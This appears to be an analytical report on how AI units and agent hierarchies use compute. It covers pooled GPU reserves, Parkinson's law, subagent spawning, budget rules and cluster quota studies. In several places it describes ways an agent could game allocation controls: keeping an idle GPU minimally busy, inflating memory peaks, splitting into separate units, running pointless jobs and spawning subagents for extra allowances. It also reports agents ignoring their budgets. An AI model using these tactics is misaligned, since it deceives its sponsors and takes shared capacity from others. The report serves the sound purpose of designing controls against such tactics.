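w × (local cover) + (1 − w) × (network cover) = b / (b + h)

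where w = ℓ / (b + h). Local cover is the probability that a location can meet its own demand, and network cover is the probability that all the stock together can meet total demand. As transfers become more expensive, local cover gets more weight.

Applied to the 25 units, with independent needs and a cost of $1 for each idle GPU and $19 for each missing one, the formula gives these results:

| Cost of moving one GPU | Spare GPUs across all units | Local cover |
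|---|---|---|
| $0 | 165 | Location doesn't matter |
| $2 | 210 | 66% |
| $5 | 421 | 80% |
| $10 | 641 | 90% |
| $20 | 822 | 95% |

A small transfer cost adds little to the reserve, but the reserve more than doubles when the cost is $5. At $20, moving an idle GPU to a unit that needs one costs as much as leaving the GPU idle and that unit short, so the units gain nothing from sharing.

For GPUs, the main drawback of a transfer is often delay. Before a GPU can serve a different model, it may have to load many gigabytes of data and restart the software that runs the model. Luo and colleagues cut this delay by a factor of up to 7.1 by keeping models in the computer's main memory, where the GPU could read them directly. Faster transfers can therefore reduce the need for local margins. But when Xiang and colleagues cut the permitted response times to a fifth of their usual values, Aegaeon no longer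 outperformed a system that kept models permanently on their GPUs, so a unit that must respond almost instantly may need its own GPU even if it seldom uses it.

Units may also need different things. A model with 70 billion parameters can take up about 140 gigabytes, so another unit's spare 12-gigabyte slice of a GPU is of little use to it. Counting that slice as spare capacity for every unit would make the pool look larger than it is. Shortages can also do more harm in some units than in others. A unit that watches for intrusions may need a reserve that overnight software tests cannot use up, although the sponsor could protect it equally well by giving it first claim on the pool.

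A pooled reserve doesn't help if it fails at the same time as the units that depend on it. A power cut in one data center or a faulty update to the software that assigns GPUs could make all 165 spare GPUs unavailable at once. Separate margins would also fail if they used the same power supply and software, so some of the spare capacity has to be independent of both. Xiang and colleagues report that Alibaba's pooled cluster spans more than one region and normally holds more GPUs than the minimum, to handle peaks in demand and equipment failures.

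## Growth in subordinates, from Parkinson's officials to AI subagents

Pooling reduces the spare capacity that 25 units need, but it doesn't stop the 25 from becoming 50. The best-known account of how offices multiply is an unsigned essay by the historian C. Northcote Parkinson in *The Economist* (Parkinson, 1955). Its opening remark, that work expands to fill the time available, is now more famous than the law it announced, which held that the number of officials grows at much the same rate whether their work increases, shrinks or disappears.

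### Parkinson's officials

Parkinson gave two causes: "An official wants to multiply subordinates, not rivals" and "Officials make work for each other." In his story, an official called A feels overworked. He could resign and lose his pension, or share the work with a colleague, B, who would then compete with him for promotion. Instead, he asks for two assistants, C and D, because one assistant would be almost his equal. When C complains of overwork, A gets two assistants for C and, to keep the peace, two more for D.

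Seven people now do what A did alone, and all of them are busy, so a record of hours worked would show no idle staff. An incoming letter passes from desk to desk, and the reply goes through several drafts before A restores it to what he would have written by himself.

Parkinson's main evidence was the Admiralty, the ministry that ran the British navy. A review of his later book in Time's *Books* column gives the figures for ships and men:

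| | 1914 | 1928 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 62 | 20 | −68% |
| Officers and men | 146,000 | 100,000 | −32% |
| Admiralty officials | 2,000 | 3,569 | +78% |

He divided the 78% by 14 years to get 5.6% a year, found a similar rate at the Colonial Office, and offered a formula, which *The Economist*'s website prints as

x = (2km + P) / n

Here x is the number of new staff needed each year, k the number of officials seeking promotion by acquiring subordinates, m the hours spent answering internal memos, P the years between appointment and retirement, and n the number of units the department administers.

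The formula is a joke. It combines people, hours and years in one sum, and it predicts more hiring as the number of things a department administers falls, although Parkinson claimed that the amount of work made no difference. He also promised that annual growth would always lie between 5.17% and 6.56%, but the Admiralty's compound growth was only about 4.2% a year. An entry apparently from the Oxford Dictionary of National Biography, posted by a forum user in *Parkinson's Law* (2009), calls the article light-hearted and its formulae pseudo-mathematical.

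The staff figures deserve to be taken seriously, but they don't show why the staff grew. Parkinson considered one rival explanation, that submarines and aircraft had made the navy more complicated to run, and replied that the dockyards' technical staff had grown by only 40%. His reply weakens that explanation but doesn't rule it out, because new technology can also create office work.

### Two models of administrative growth

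Klimek, Hanel and Thurner (2008), in *Parkinson's Law Quantified*, replaced the joke formula with a working model. Each year a junior official wins promotion with probability p and receives r new subordinates. Officials also quit at a rate γ, and a fraction q of the junior staff reaches retirement. The staff then changes each year by a factor of

λ = (1 − γ + (r − 1)p)(1 − q)

If λ is above 1, the staff grows exponentially. Suppose 5% of juniors win promotion each year and get two subordinates each, 1% of officials quit each year, and careers last 40 years. The staff then grows by about 3.8% a year and doubles in under 19 years. With one subordinate per promotion, the staff shrinks, because each newcomer only fills the place of the official who moved up.

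This model doesn't include the amount of work, so it shows what follows from Parkinson's assumption but doesn't test it. Klimek and colleagues did test another of his claims, that cabinets work badly once they have more than about 20 members. Across 197 countries and territories, those with larger cabinets tended to have lower human development and less political stability. But instability may also cause large cabinets, for example when a government has to include many factions.

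*What Leads to Administrative Bloat?* (Yang and Grenier, 2024) models growth that doesn't depend on anyone wanting subordinates. Managers create processes, such as approval forms and training requirements, to solve real problems. The processes later become obsolete, but staff still have to carry them out until someone removes them.

The typical simulated organization has 50 employees and 8,571 working hours a month. Creating an administrative process takes 24 hours, and running it takes 15 hours a month, so 571 processes would use up every working hour. A process stays useful for five years on average. Removing an obsolete process takes 72 hours if all processes are obsolete, but 144 hours if only half are, because staff must also examine the useful ones.

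Managers spend their hours on administration first, then divide the rest among production, creating processes and removing them. This produces a feedback loop, because more processes leave fewer hours for finding the obsolete ones. The organization either settles at a stable level of administration or drifts toward the point where administration takes all of the managers' time. If managers create processes too readily, the second outcome occurs however willing they are to remove them. Faster change in the environment also makes it more likely.

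Yang and Grenier then tried several remedies on a simulated organization headed for runaway growth. Permanently adding moderately fewer processes and removing moderately more worked, but a much stronger one-year campaign failed, as did removing half of all processes at random. Giving production a higher priority often increased the share of time wasted on obsolete processes, because it left less time to remove them. They did not fit the model to the records of a real organization.

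The AI unit that adds a safeguard after every failure and never removes one resembles this organization. An agent that reviews safeguards could reduce the time needed to remove one to far less than 72 hours. But a safeguard written for one version of a model may become obsolete in months, when the next version arrives.

### How an agent starts subagents

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the process for a product that answers research questions:

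1. A lead agent reads the question, plans the research and saves the plan, because the system cuts off the agent's working text beyond 200,000 tokens.
2. It starts several subagents and gives each one written instructions, which should cover the goal, the form of the answer, the tools to use and the limits of the task.
3. Each subagent searches in its own session, judges what it finds and reports back.
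4. The lead agent waits for the whole batch, reads the reports and decides whether to start more subagents.
5. When it has enough, a separate agent matches the claims in the final report to their sources.

In Anthropic's data, a single agent used about four times as many tokens as a chat. A system of several agents used about 15 times as many as a chat, or nearly four times as many as a single agent.

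Part of the increase comes from coordination. If each subagent reads 5,000 tokens of instructions and background, and the lead agent reads a 2,000-token report from each, three subagents add 21,000 tokens of reading that a single agent would avoid, and 50 add 350,000. If subagents also message each other, there are three possible pairs among three subagents and 1,225 among 50. These messages are the closest parallel to Parkinson's officials making work for each other.

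Anthropic's early agents sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question, and subagents distracted each other with too many updates. When the lead agent gave only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, two subagents did the same work on current supply chains while a third studied the car-chip crisis of 2021. Anthropic then added rules to its agents' instructions: one agent for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research.

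Some of the extra tokens were useful. On Anthropic's internal test, a team led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed the same model working alone by 90.2%. But the team used far more tokens, and on BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the differences in performance. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from dividing the work and how much from using more tokens.

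### Training an orchestrator to delegate

Anthropic controlled delegation mainly through written instructions, while the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained a model to delegate. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), introduces Agent Swarm, in which the model splits a complex task into parts and runs them at the same time. Starting a subagent is one of the actions the orchestrator learns to take, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), and a swarm can have up to 100 subagents and 1,500 steps.

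The training began with the opposite of Parkinson's problem. According to Kimi's announcement, an orchestrator tends to fall back on doing everything itself, which is called "serial collapse". The developers therefore added a reward for starting subagents to the reward for solving the task. Alone, that addition would have rewarded the orchestrator for starting subagents for no purpose, or "spurious parallelism", so a third reward, for subtasks that subagents complete, was meant to prevent this. An orchestrator could still earn the third reward by splitting a job into dozens of trivial subtasks, but a separate measure of "critical steps" penalizes splitting that brings no real progress.

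The commentary *Kimi K2.5: Still Worth It After Two Weeks?* says that both extra rewards fade to zero during training, so that by the end only success at the task is rewarded. It also gives Moonshot's own results, in which the swarm raised the BrowseComp score from 60.6% to 78.4% and finished suitable tasks 3 to 4.5 times faster.

None of the three rewards penalizes total token use. A swarm that finishes in a third of the time with 20 subagents may use several times the compute of a single agent, and this training would still favor it if it solved more tasks. The number of subagents depends on instructions and rewards. Anthropic's agents started too many and Moonshot's orchestrator started too few, so there is no sign of a general tendency to add subordinates.

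### What would make subagents persist

In Parkinson's account, the subordinates C and D stay until they retire, and having them helps official A win promotion. An AI agent gains no rank from its subagents, and most subagents disappear when their task ends. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes language-model agents as typically ephemeral and therefore relies on stopping an agent that overspends rather than punishing it.

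A subagent's short life doesn't necessarily limit the total number of agents, because it may start others before it ends. If each agent starts an average of 0.5 others, a task involves two agents on average, including the first. An average of 0.9 gives ten agents. At an average of one or more, the expected total is unlimited unless a rule or a shortage of resources caps it.

Subagents could also accumulate because nobody stops them. Suppose an organization starts 1,000 a day and each works for six minutes. On average, only about four are working at any moment. But if 1% fail to shut down, ten are left over each day, which adds up to 900 after 90 days. Idle ones may cost little, but any that keep calling the model can be expensive. Ye and Tan describe a case from late 2025 in which two of a system's four agents, with no stopping condition or spending limit, kept asking each other for clarification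 for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill.

An orchestrator may also have a good reason to keep a subagent. A subagent that has read a large codebase can take the next task without reading it again. Other subagents have standing duties, such as watching for errors, and keep running until someone decides the duty is obsolete, as in Yang and Grenier's model.

Finally, an organization could create an equivalent of rank by basing a unit's next budget on how many agents it ran last month. Stopping an idle subagent would then reduce the unit's next budget. An evaluator could test for this effect by giving similar orchestrators the same work and tying the next budget to agent count for only half of them. If that half kept more idle subagents than the other half, the allocation rule would be the cause.

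### Who pays for a subagent's subagents

A parent's reason to start subagents also depends on whose money they spend. Suppose the first agent has $10 and every agent starts three others, until there are three levels below the first. This makes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 agents. If each has a separate allowance of $10, together they can spend $400 without any agent exceeding its limit. With an allowance of b, k children per agent and d levels below the first, the most they can spend is

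b(k^(d+1) − 1) / (k − 1)

A fourth level raises the total to $1,210. With ten children per agent and three levels, it is $11,110.

| Rule | Most the agents can spend | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate $10 allowance for each agent, three levels | $400 | Every new agent adds $10 |
| Separate $10 allowances, depth limit of one level | $40 with three children, $510 with 50 | Doesn't limit the number of children |
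| One $10 budget shared by all descendants | $10 | One branch can spend everything |
| Parent's $10 divided among its children | $10 | Money can sit unused in one branch |

Giving each subagent a separate allowance also rewards agents for creating more of them. An agent that has spent its $10 can start a subagent with another $10 to continue the work. Under a shared or divided budget, starting a subagent adds no money. Dividing the budget also limits the depth of the hierarchy without a separate rule. If the top agent starts with $10, and each parent keeps a quarter of its money and gives a quarter to each of three children, an agent three levels down receives about 16 cents, which may not pay for any useful work.

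Passing a spending ceiling from parent to child doesn't necessarily divide the budget. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe a protocol, AIP, in which no agent can pass on a higher dollar ceiling than its own. The ceiling applies to each authorization separately, so ten subagents could each hold a valid ceiling of $10, and other software has to add up what they spend.

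Under Ye and Tan's contracts, the subagents' budgets can't add up to more than their parent's. The parent typically keeps 10% to 15% in reserve, and unspent budget returns to a common pool, which reduces the amount left in finished branches. None of the eight widely used agent frameworks they examined had such a rule, though all could limit an agent's running time and number of rounds.

In a test of the rule on 50 research topics with a team of three agents, the allocations never exceeded the total, but one agent used 56,000 tokens against a limit of 40,000 before the software stopped it. Software often receives the token count only when a call ends, so one large call can exceed an agent's limit even when the allocations stay within the total. A shared budget has the same problem. If 40 agents each begin a 20-cent call when one cent remains, they overspend by almost $8 unless the software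 reserves the cost of each call in advance.

Lost messages can also cause overspending even when the coordinator divides the budget correctly. In an example from Zhu and Wang, a coordinator is allowed two payments and allots one to each of two workers. The second worker makes its payment. The first sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost. The coordinator assumes that the first worker has failed and gives its allowance to the second worker, which uses it. Then the original request goes through, and the workers have made three payments. Zhu and Wang propose counting the money as spent until the payment system confirms what happened.

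They also show that a shared budget can't remain both safe and available when agents lose contact with each other. If two groups of agents can both see the last $1 but can't reach each other, both may spend it. Dividing the money beforehand lets each group keep spending its share, but a group that runs out can't use what the other has left until they are back in contact.

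## Quotas and idle reservations in shared computing clusters

Computing clusters, groups of machines shared by many teams in a company or university, have also long had capacity sitting unused by some teams while others run short. Cluster records show what each team requested and used, so they are some of the most direct evidence on idle capacity, although nearly all of this evidence concerns human teams.

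### From a request to a released GPU

A scheduler is the program that decides which jobs run, when, and on which machines. Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads*, describe how Microsoft's scheduler handled a job that trains a model:

1. Each product group has a quota of GPUs. A user states how many GPUs the job needs, and the job joins the group's queue. A group that has used up its quota can borrow GPUs that other groups aren't using.
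2. The job's GPUs must all start together, preferably on the same machine or on machines with a fast connection. The scheduler holds the GPUs it finds for two or three minutes while it looks for the rest. If it can't find enough, it lets them go and tries again, and after several failures it accepts GPUs that are further apart.
3. The job has sole use of its GPUs until it finishes or fails, its owner stops it, or the scheduler interrupts it to give another group its fair share. Such an interruption is called preemption. The scheduler resorts to it only when 90% of the cluster's GPUs are in use.

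A reservation sets capacity aside for a unit or a job, whether or not that capacity is used. Suppose an AI unit has a quota of 140 GPUs and its jobs hold 110 of them. Ten of those are waiting for software to load, and the other 100 are busy half the time. The unit uses 79% of its quota if an administrator counts every GPU its jobs hold, 71% if only running jobs count, and 36% if only busy time counts. None of these figures measures how much the unit is hoarding, which depends on whether it could release the idle capacity and whether anyone else could use it.

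### Low use with technical causes

Jeon and colleagues analyzed 96,260 jobs that ran between October and December 2017 on thousands of GPUs. On average, the GPUs that jobs held were active 52% of the time. Actual use was probably lower, because the counters registered a GPU as active even if only part of it was working.

Much of this loss was technical. GPUs sit idle while they wait for data or for results from other GPUs working on the same job. In a controlled test, a pair of GPUs training an image-recognition model was active 57.7% of the time in one server and 49.6% when split between two. The figure fell to 36.5% when other jobs used the same network connection. A team could not have lent out this idle time, because the GPUs had no efficient way to switch between jobs.

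A long queue also does not prove that other teams are hoarding. Among jobs that needed at least two GPUs, about 80% of the waiting time arose because free GPUs were too scattered, and quota limits caused the rest.

High GPU use can also hide waste. About 2,500 jobs recorded their progress in enough detail to show when they stopped improving much. The successful ones spent an average of 62% of their GPU time on the last 0.1% of improvement. Some of that improvement may have been worth having, but all of that time would appear as good use in a record of GPU activity.

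*Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies the largest recent record, which covers 155,410 GPUs and 81 departments at Alibaba over six months of 2025. Jobs with guaranteed resources held 68% of the GPUs. Some of the rest were hard to use. For example, a two-GPU job on an eight-GPU machine leaves six GPUs that can't serve a job needing all eight. Other machines had free GPUs but no free processor cores. Such problems ruled out 28% of the idle GPUs for a job that needed eight GPUs and 128 cores.

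Jobs can also hold GPUs without ever starting. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) examined 40 million records from the same cluster and found that 52.7% of jobs placed on a machine with enough GPUs never became ready to run. The figure counts records, most of them from batch jobs, and the median job's declared duration was 25 minutes, so it doesn't mean that over half of all GPU time was lost. Nor is it evidence of hoarding, because the owners presumably wanted the jobs to run.

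*Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) found that half of all jobs on a university cluster of 319 GPUs used under 5% of their GPU's computing units on average. It notes that clusters often give a job exclusive use of a GPU for the whole reservation, even if the job needs little of it. Penrose described this kind of surplus, which arises because a resource comes only in fixed sizes.

### Requests with room to spare

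A different kind of gap arises when people ask for more than their jobs will use. Google asks its engineers to set a limit on the memory and processor time each job may take. Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues (2020), in *Autopilot*, describe a program that sets these limits automatically, and they define slack as the part of the limit that a job doesn't use. They compared memory slack in 20,000 jobs, 5,000 of each type:

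| How the job's memory limit was set | Average slack |
|---|---|
| By hand, with a job stopped as soon as it exceeds the limit | 60% |
| By hand, with a job allowed to exceed the limit if the machine has room | 46% |
| Automatically, from statistics on recent use | 31% |
| Automatically, by machine learning | 23% |

Engineers had chosen which jobs to automate, so the automated jobs may have differed from the others in other ways. Rzadca and colleagues therefore also followed 500 jobs that switched to Autopilot in the same month. The jobs' average slack fell from 75% to 20%, which saved the memory capacity of 1,708 machines. Automated jobs also ran out of memory less often, perhaps partly because Autopilot uses the more lenient kind of limit.

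Google already charged teams for what they reserved and counted it against their quotas. Rzadca and colleagues say both measures helped only a little, because the savings from a tighter limit are usually far smaller than the harm to a job's owner if the job runs out of memory. Much of this slack was therefore probably a safety margin, though much larger than most of the jobs needed.

In scientific computing, users request machines and estimate how long they will need them. The scheduler stops a job if it runs past that time. It also uses the estimates for backfilling, which means fitting short jobs into the gaps before a large job can start. Studies of supercomputer records have repeatedly found that users request much more time than their jobs take, even though a job with a shorter request may start sooner.

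In *Are User Runtime Estimates Inherently Inaccurate?* (2004), Cynthia Bailey Lee and colleagues tested why users overestimate how long their jobs will run. They asked users for a second estimate, promised not to stop any job that exceeded it, and rewarded accuracy. Some users gave better estimates, but average accuracy improved little. Poor forecasting seems to explain much of the excess. An inflated runtime estimate does less harm than an inflated memory limit, since a job that ends early releases its machines, but the scheduler may have delayed other jobs unnecessarily by planning around the estimate.

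The closest thing to hoarding in Alibaba's records is what Li and colleagues call defensive reservation. Users said they reserve extra GPUs for daily traffic peaks, equipment failures and special events. Idle standby capacity peaked at 10,000 GPU-hours around midnight. A department that reserves a GPU for the midday peak is keeping a safety margin, but it is hoarding if it refuses to lend that GPU at midnight, when others could use it.

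### Why a team keeps capacity it isn't using

One reason units keep idle GPUs is that getting them back can take a long time. Suppose a unit has a GPU that it won't use this week but has a 20% chance of needing next week, when each hour of delay would cost it $10. Giving up the GPU has an expected cost of $1 if regaining it takes half an hour, and about $1,000 if it takes three weeks. A charge of $2 an hour for the idle GPU, or $336 a week, would be enough to make the unit release it in the first case but not in the second. With no charge, the unit would keep the GPU in both cases.

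At Alibaba, nine out of ten guaranteed tasks started within 101 seconds, so a department risked little delay by stopping a job if it kept its quota. A unit that gives up its quota may wait longer to regain it, because it may have to persuade a manager.

The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* relays a Bloomberg report that Google's researchers are competing for the company's own AI chips, which Google also sells to Anthropic and Meta. Oren Etzioni, who formerly led the Allen Institute for AI, described the result as an internal market in which managers' seniority determines who gets compute. Google did not dispute the internal competition on the record, but said compute is scarce throughout the industry. The report is evidence of scarcity rather than of idle chips, but if Etzioni is right, a junior team that gives up chips has good reason to doubt it will get them back.

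OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman described a similar process in a 2025 interview. Senior leaders divide compute between research and products, research leaders divide their part among projects, and a small team finds GPUs for new projects by looking for existing projects that are winding down. Such a team can recover capacity that a usage record would show as busy, but only if it knows what each project is doing. Project leaders also have a reason to say their work isn't finished.

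When quotas depend on past use or holdings, teams have another reason to keep idle capacity, because releasing it may lower their next quota. tianpan.co's *The Inter-Team Token Budget War*, a practitioner's blog post, recommends basing quotas for language-model tokens on past use, forecasts and strategic priority. It describes a typical case in which one team's heavy use slows another's product, and a third team learns to inflate its next forecast, as in the rationing game discussed earlier under shared reserves. The post recommends comparing forecasts with actual use and cutting the quotas of teams that asked for too much. A team could defeat this by running pointless jobs until its use matched its forecast.

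### Automatic resizing

Autopilot sets a job's memory limit from its past use instead of the user's estimate. Its simpler version records the job's peak memory in every five-minute period and gives recent periods more weight, halving that weight every 48 hours. For a job that can't tolerate running out of memory, it starts from the highest recent peak. For a somewhat more tolerant job, it starts from a level that covers 98% of recent use, counting periods of heavy use more. It then adds a safety margin of 10–15%.

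A unit could exploit this by creating its own peaks. Suppose a job needs 100 gigabytes. If it briefly fills 140 gigabytes with useless data, the first rule will give it a limit of 154 to 161 gigabytes. Under the second rule, the job would have to hold the 140 gigabytes for about an hour, because a single short peak makes up less than 2% of recent use. A sponsor can therefore make the trick harder by ignoring brief peaks, but then a job that really needs extra memory for brief periods may run out.

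### Lending capacity and taking it back

Preemption lets a unit keep its guarantee without leaving its GPUs idle. *No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026) describes the system at Runway, which develops video-generating models. In its example, three teams have reserved 80, 40 and 32 GPUs but are using 64, 24 and 0. Experiments that can tolerate interruption borrow the 64 idle GPUs through a shared queue. When an owner needs its GPUs, the scheduler interrupts the lowest-priority borrowers first and, among those with equal priority, the ones that have run for the shortest time.

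Runway says that this raised GPU use by over 20 percentage points. *Borrowing the Night* (Dorsey and Kafonek, 2026) describes a separate system that moves GPUs from customer service to research at night and returns them before the morning peak. At Alibaba, interruptible jobs raised the share of GPUs allocated to jobs from 68% to 93%. Departments there can also put GPUs on standby, which lets others use them while the owner's software stays ready to resume. *GFS* (2025) forecasts each team's demand to decide how much to lend, and reports 33% fewer interruptions.

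At Runway, it can take 20 to 30 minutes for jobs on borrowed GPUs to shut down and the owner's job to start. A unit that can't wait that long could run a pointless job on its reserved GPUs so that nobody can borrow them. A borrower could also exploit the order in which jobs are interrupted by starting a placeholder job early and feeding real work into it later, when its long running time protects it from preemption. Because a cut in a team's quota at Runway doesn't immediately stop jobs that are already running, a unit that expected a cut could start several long jobs first.

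### Expiry of idle reservations

A simpler rule takes back any reservation that stays idle for too long. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) defines idle capacity as machines with GPU use below 5% for 30 minutes, and the rule could use this threshold. If the cluster samples use once a minute, an agent could keep an idle reservation by writing a script, in seconds, that keeps the GPU busy for one minute in every 30.

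A higher threshold would catch this script but also flag some honest work. Many jobs in the university cluster used very little of their GPUs, and a server waiting for urgent requests may be idle for hours. A sponsor could instead check whether anyone used a job's results, but that takes more effort than reading a counter, and a unit could generate reports that look useful. Charging for GPU time would discourage fake work if the unit had other uses for the money. Auctions for cluster capacity depend on the same condition.

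### Dominant resource fairness

Teams that need different mixes of resources are hard to compare, so in 2011 Ali Ghodsi and colleagues proposed dominant resource fairness. A team's dominant resource is the one for which it takes the largest share of the cluster's total, and the scheduler is designed to equalize that share across teams.

Suppose a cluster has 90 GPUs and 1,080 processor cores. Each of unit A's tasks needs one GPU and 4 cores, and each of unit B's needs one GPU and 24 cores. The rule gives A 60 tasks, which take two-thirds of the GPUs, and B 30 tasks, which take two-thirds of the cores. If A claimed that each of its tasks needed 24 cores, the scheduler would treat the two units alike. The cores would run out at 45 tasks in total, and A would get at most 23 instead of 60.

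Lying about the mix therefore backfires, but the rule has other weaknesses. A unit with only 40 useful tasks could claim to have 60 without losing anything, and B would get less than it otherwise could. Unit A could also split in two. Three units would then each get 40% of their dominant resource, which would raise A's total from 60 GPUs to 72 and cut B's from 30 to 18. An orchestrator that can register its subagents as separate units could do this easily, so the sponsor should assign the share to the whole unit. The rule also doesn't account for past use, so a unit that gives up GPUs this week has no claim to extra ones next week.

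### Karma's credits

Midhul Vuppalapati and colleagues designed Karma, a scheduler published in 2023 that uses credits to track each unit's past use. Units earn credits by taking less than their share and spend them by taking more. Karma guarantees only part of each share and offers the rest to whichever unit has the most credits.

For example, two units each have a share of 100 GPUs, of which 50 are guaranteed. In the first week A needs 60 and B needs 140, so both get what they need. A gains 40 credits and B loses 40. In the second week A needs 140 and B needs 100.

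| | First week | Second week, no credits | Second week, with credits | Two-week total, no credits | Two-week total, with credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 60 | 100 | 140 | 160 | 200 |
| Unit B | 140 | 100 | 60 | 240 | 200 |

A gains nothing from leaving 40 GPUs to B unless it earns credits that let it get them back when it needs them. Credits also discourage pointless jobs, because a unit that ran them in the first week would have fewer credits in the second.

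The scheme still has weaknesses. A unit that could predict everyone's needs might gain by claiming less than it needs now to collect credits for a more crowded week. If every new unit starts with some credits, an orchestrator could create units just to spend them. Most subagents also won't exist next week, so credits are worthless to them. A subagent near the end of its task would have no reason to release a GPU early unless its credits passed to its parent.

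## What current AI agents do with the budgets they are given

Experiments that give budgets to AI agents are more recent than most of those cluster records, and most of them count tokens spent on coding or other short tasks. So far, they mostly show agents spending without regard to cost, with little sign of agents requesting more than their tasks need or keeping allowances they have no use for. A sponsor can check requests and take back unused allowances, but neither measure helps against an agent that spends every token on work of little value.

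### Asking for more

Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* is the most direct test of how agents ask for more budget. Ramp sells corporate cards and spending-control software, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that agents can't manage their own budgets. It gave GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, real programming problems to fix and 50,000 tokens for each. A counter showed the agent how many tokens remained, with a warning that the task would fail if they ran out. The agent also had a tool for requesting more.

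In over 5,000 turns, the agent never used the tool to request more budget. An agent seeking a large budget would have used it because requests had almost no downside, and so would an agent seeking only to finish the task, because running out meant failure. The result therefore suggests that the agent ignored its budget rather than judged it sufficient.

Ramp then made the agent choose between extending its budget and ending its work whenever it reached the limit. The agent chose the extension 97% of the time when that was the default and 79% of the time when the wording was neutral. Wording alone changed the rate by 18 percentage points, which suggests that the agent had no firm estimate of what more tokens were worth.

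Neither percentage measures whether the agent asked for more than it needed. The agent could not specify an amount, the extension had no downside for it, and refusing meant abandoning a job it had been told to complete. A conscientious employee might have made the same choice. A better test would let the agent request a specific amount and compare that with the amount the job then used.

### Estimating the remaining cost

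Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested how well five models could predict the resources a task would require. The tasks were a box-pushing puzzle, web-style searches, software repair and warehouse management. In the warehouse task, the budget consisted of money, weeks and storage space. They recorded each agent's attempt, replayed the record up to each turn, and asked the same model how much more of these resources the task would require. The model could give a range or mark the task as impossible.

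In all 20 combinations of model and task type, the predicted ranges were too low more often than too high. Even in the best combination, Gemini 3.1 Pro in the warehouse, the range contained the true figure only half the time. In attempts that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and their predictions became much more pessimistic only in the last fifth. Models that were better at the tasks were only slightly better at these forecasts.

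Unlike the human subordinates in budgeting experiments, the models could not get more by giving a high estimate. The study therefore measures how well the models forecast, and it suggests that an honest request from one of these agents would usually be too small.

Honest underestimates can still lead to overspending. Suppose a unit estimates that a job will take 100,000 tokens, but it will actually take 150,000. The finished job is worth 120,000 tokens to the sponsor, so the sponsor would have refused it if it had known the true figure. But once the unit has used the first 100,000, the sponsor can get something worth 120,000 for another 50,000, so it should approve the extension. A sponsor looking for inflated first requests would miss this problem.

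Warnings of failure were more useful than cost estimates. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each attempt when the model first declared the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed attempts, depending on the model. Stopping then would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Training also improved the models' warnings of failure more than their cost estimates. A small model's accuracy at judging whether a puzzle attempt would succeed rose from 25.5% to about 90% after it learned from examples. Even after further training by reinforcement learning, its cost ranges contained the true figure only 47% of the time. Reinforcement learning without the examples produced a model that either declared every task impossible or gave answers in an invalid format. What models learned on one kind of task carried over poorly to another,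 so a unit might need new training whenever its work changed.

### Spending without regard to cost

The token counter in Ramp's experiment hardly changed the agents' spending or success rates, and agents from several model families never mentioned the budget in over 14,000 messages. Telling the agents that their grade would fall as they used more tokens also made no difference.

In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) tested more carefully whether telling an agent its budget helps. Any extra sentence in an agent's instructions might change its behavior, so they included a placebo, an unrelated sentence of similar length saying that the task was part of a batch of evaluations. In the main experiment, an open model tried to repair 136 short programs four times under each of five conditions. The budget was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts.

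| Condition | Runs that solved the task | Tokens per run | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No budget | 73.5% | 10,088 | 13,720 |
| Budget stated but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 | 12,136 |
| Budget enforced without a message | 53.5% | 630 | 1,179 |
| Budget enforced, with the unrelated sentence | 60.7% | 602 | 992 |
| Budget enforced and stated | 57.9% | 609 | 1,053 |

Stating the budget raised the success rate by 4.4 points compared with silent enforcement, but the placebo, an unrelated sentence, raised it by 7.2 points. The gain from stating the budget therefore isn't evidence that the budget information itself helped. Success was 2.8 points lower with the stated budget than with the placebo (95% confidence interval from 6.2 points lower to 0.7 points higher). Updating the agent on its remaining tokens at every turn didn't help, and neither did telling it to plan its work to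 stay within the budget.

Enforcing the budget lowered the success rate by 20 points and cut the tokens per solved task to about a twelfth. Without a budget, a quarter of the runs continued until they reached a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens, and those runs must have used most of the tokens.

Removing the silent limit added about 9,500 tokens per run and 20 successes per 100 runs, so each additional success took about 47,000 tokens, 40 times the average under the limit. This might still be worthwhile, since 47,000 tokens from a small model are cheap and a working program may be valuable. An agent that ignores its budget can't weigh that cost against the program's value, so the sponsor has to do so when setting the limit.

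Nabi and colleagues tested small open models on short repairs, and they caution that more capable models may respond differently to a stated budget. Ramp's results with GPT-5.4 suggest that the problem also occurs in larger models, though Ramp's article gives much less detail about its experiments.

*Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more reason to economize. Agents competed on sets of 12 programming problems and paid for tokens, hints and tests from a fixed supply of credits. They were ranked by points, and ties went to the agent that had used fewer credits. Halving the credits cut the average score of Google's Gemini-2.5-pro from 13.2 to 8.3 out of a possible 54, but doubling them left it at about 13.0. Above the original limit, the agent's ability limited its score, so a sponsor that granted more credits would only have created slack.

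The agents also spent their budgets differently. Gemini-2.5-pro attempted many problems and won about 70% of its contests against GPT-5-Codex, which attempted fewer but usually got them right. Two copies of Gemini-2.5-pro could get very different results in the same contest. A copy that began with a problem it couldn't solve tended to use up its credits and become too cautious, while one that began with an easy problem took sensible risks afterward. A sponsor that watched only one run could easily misjudge how much the agent normally needs.

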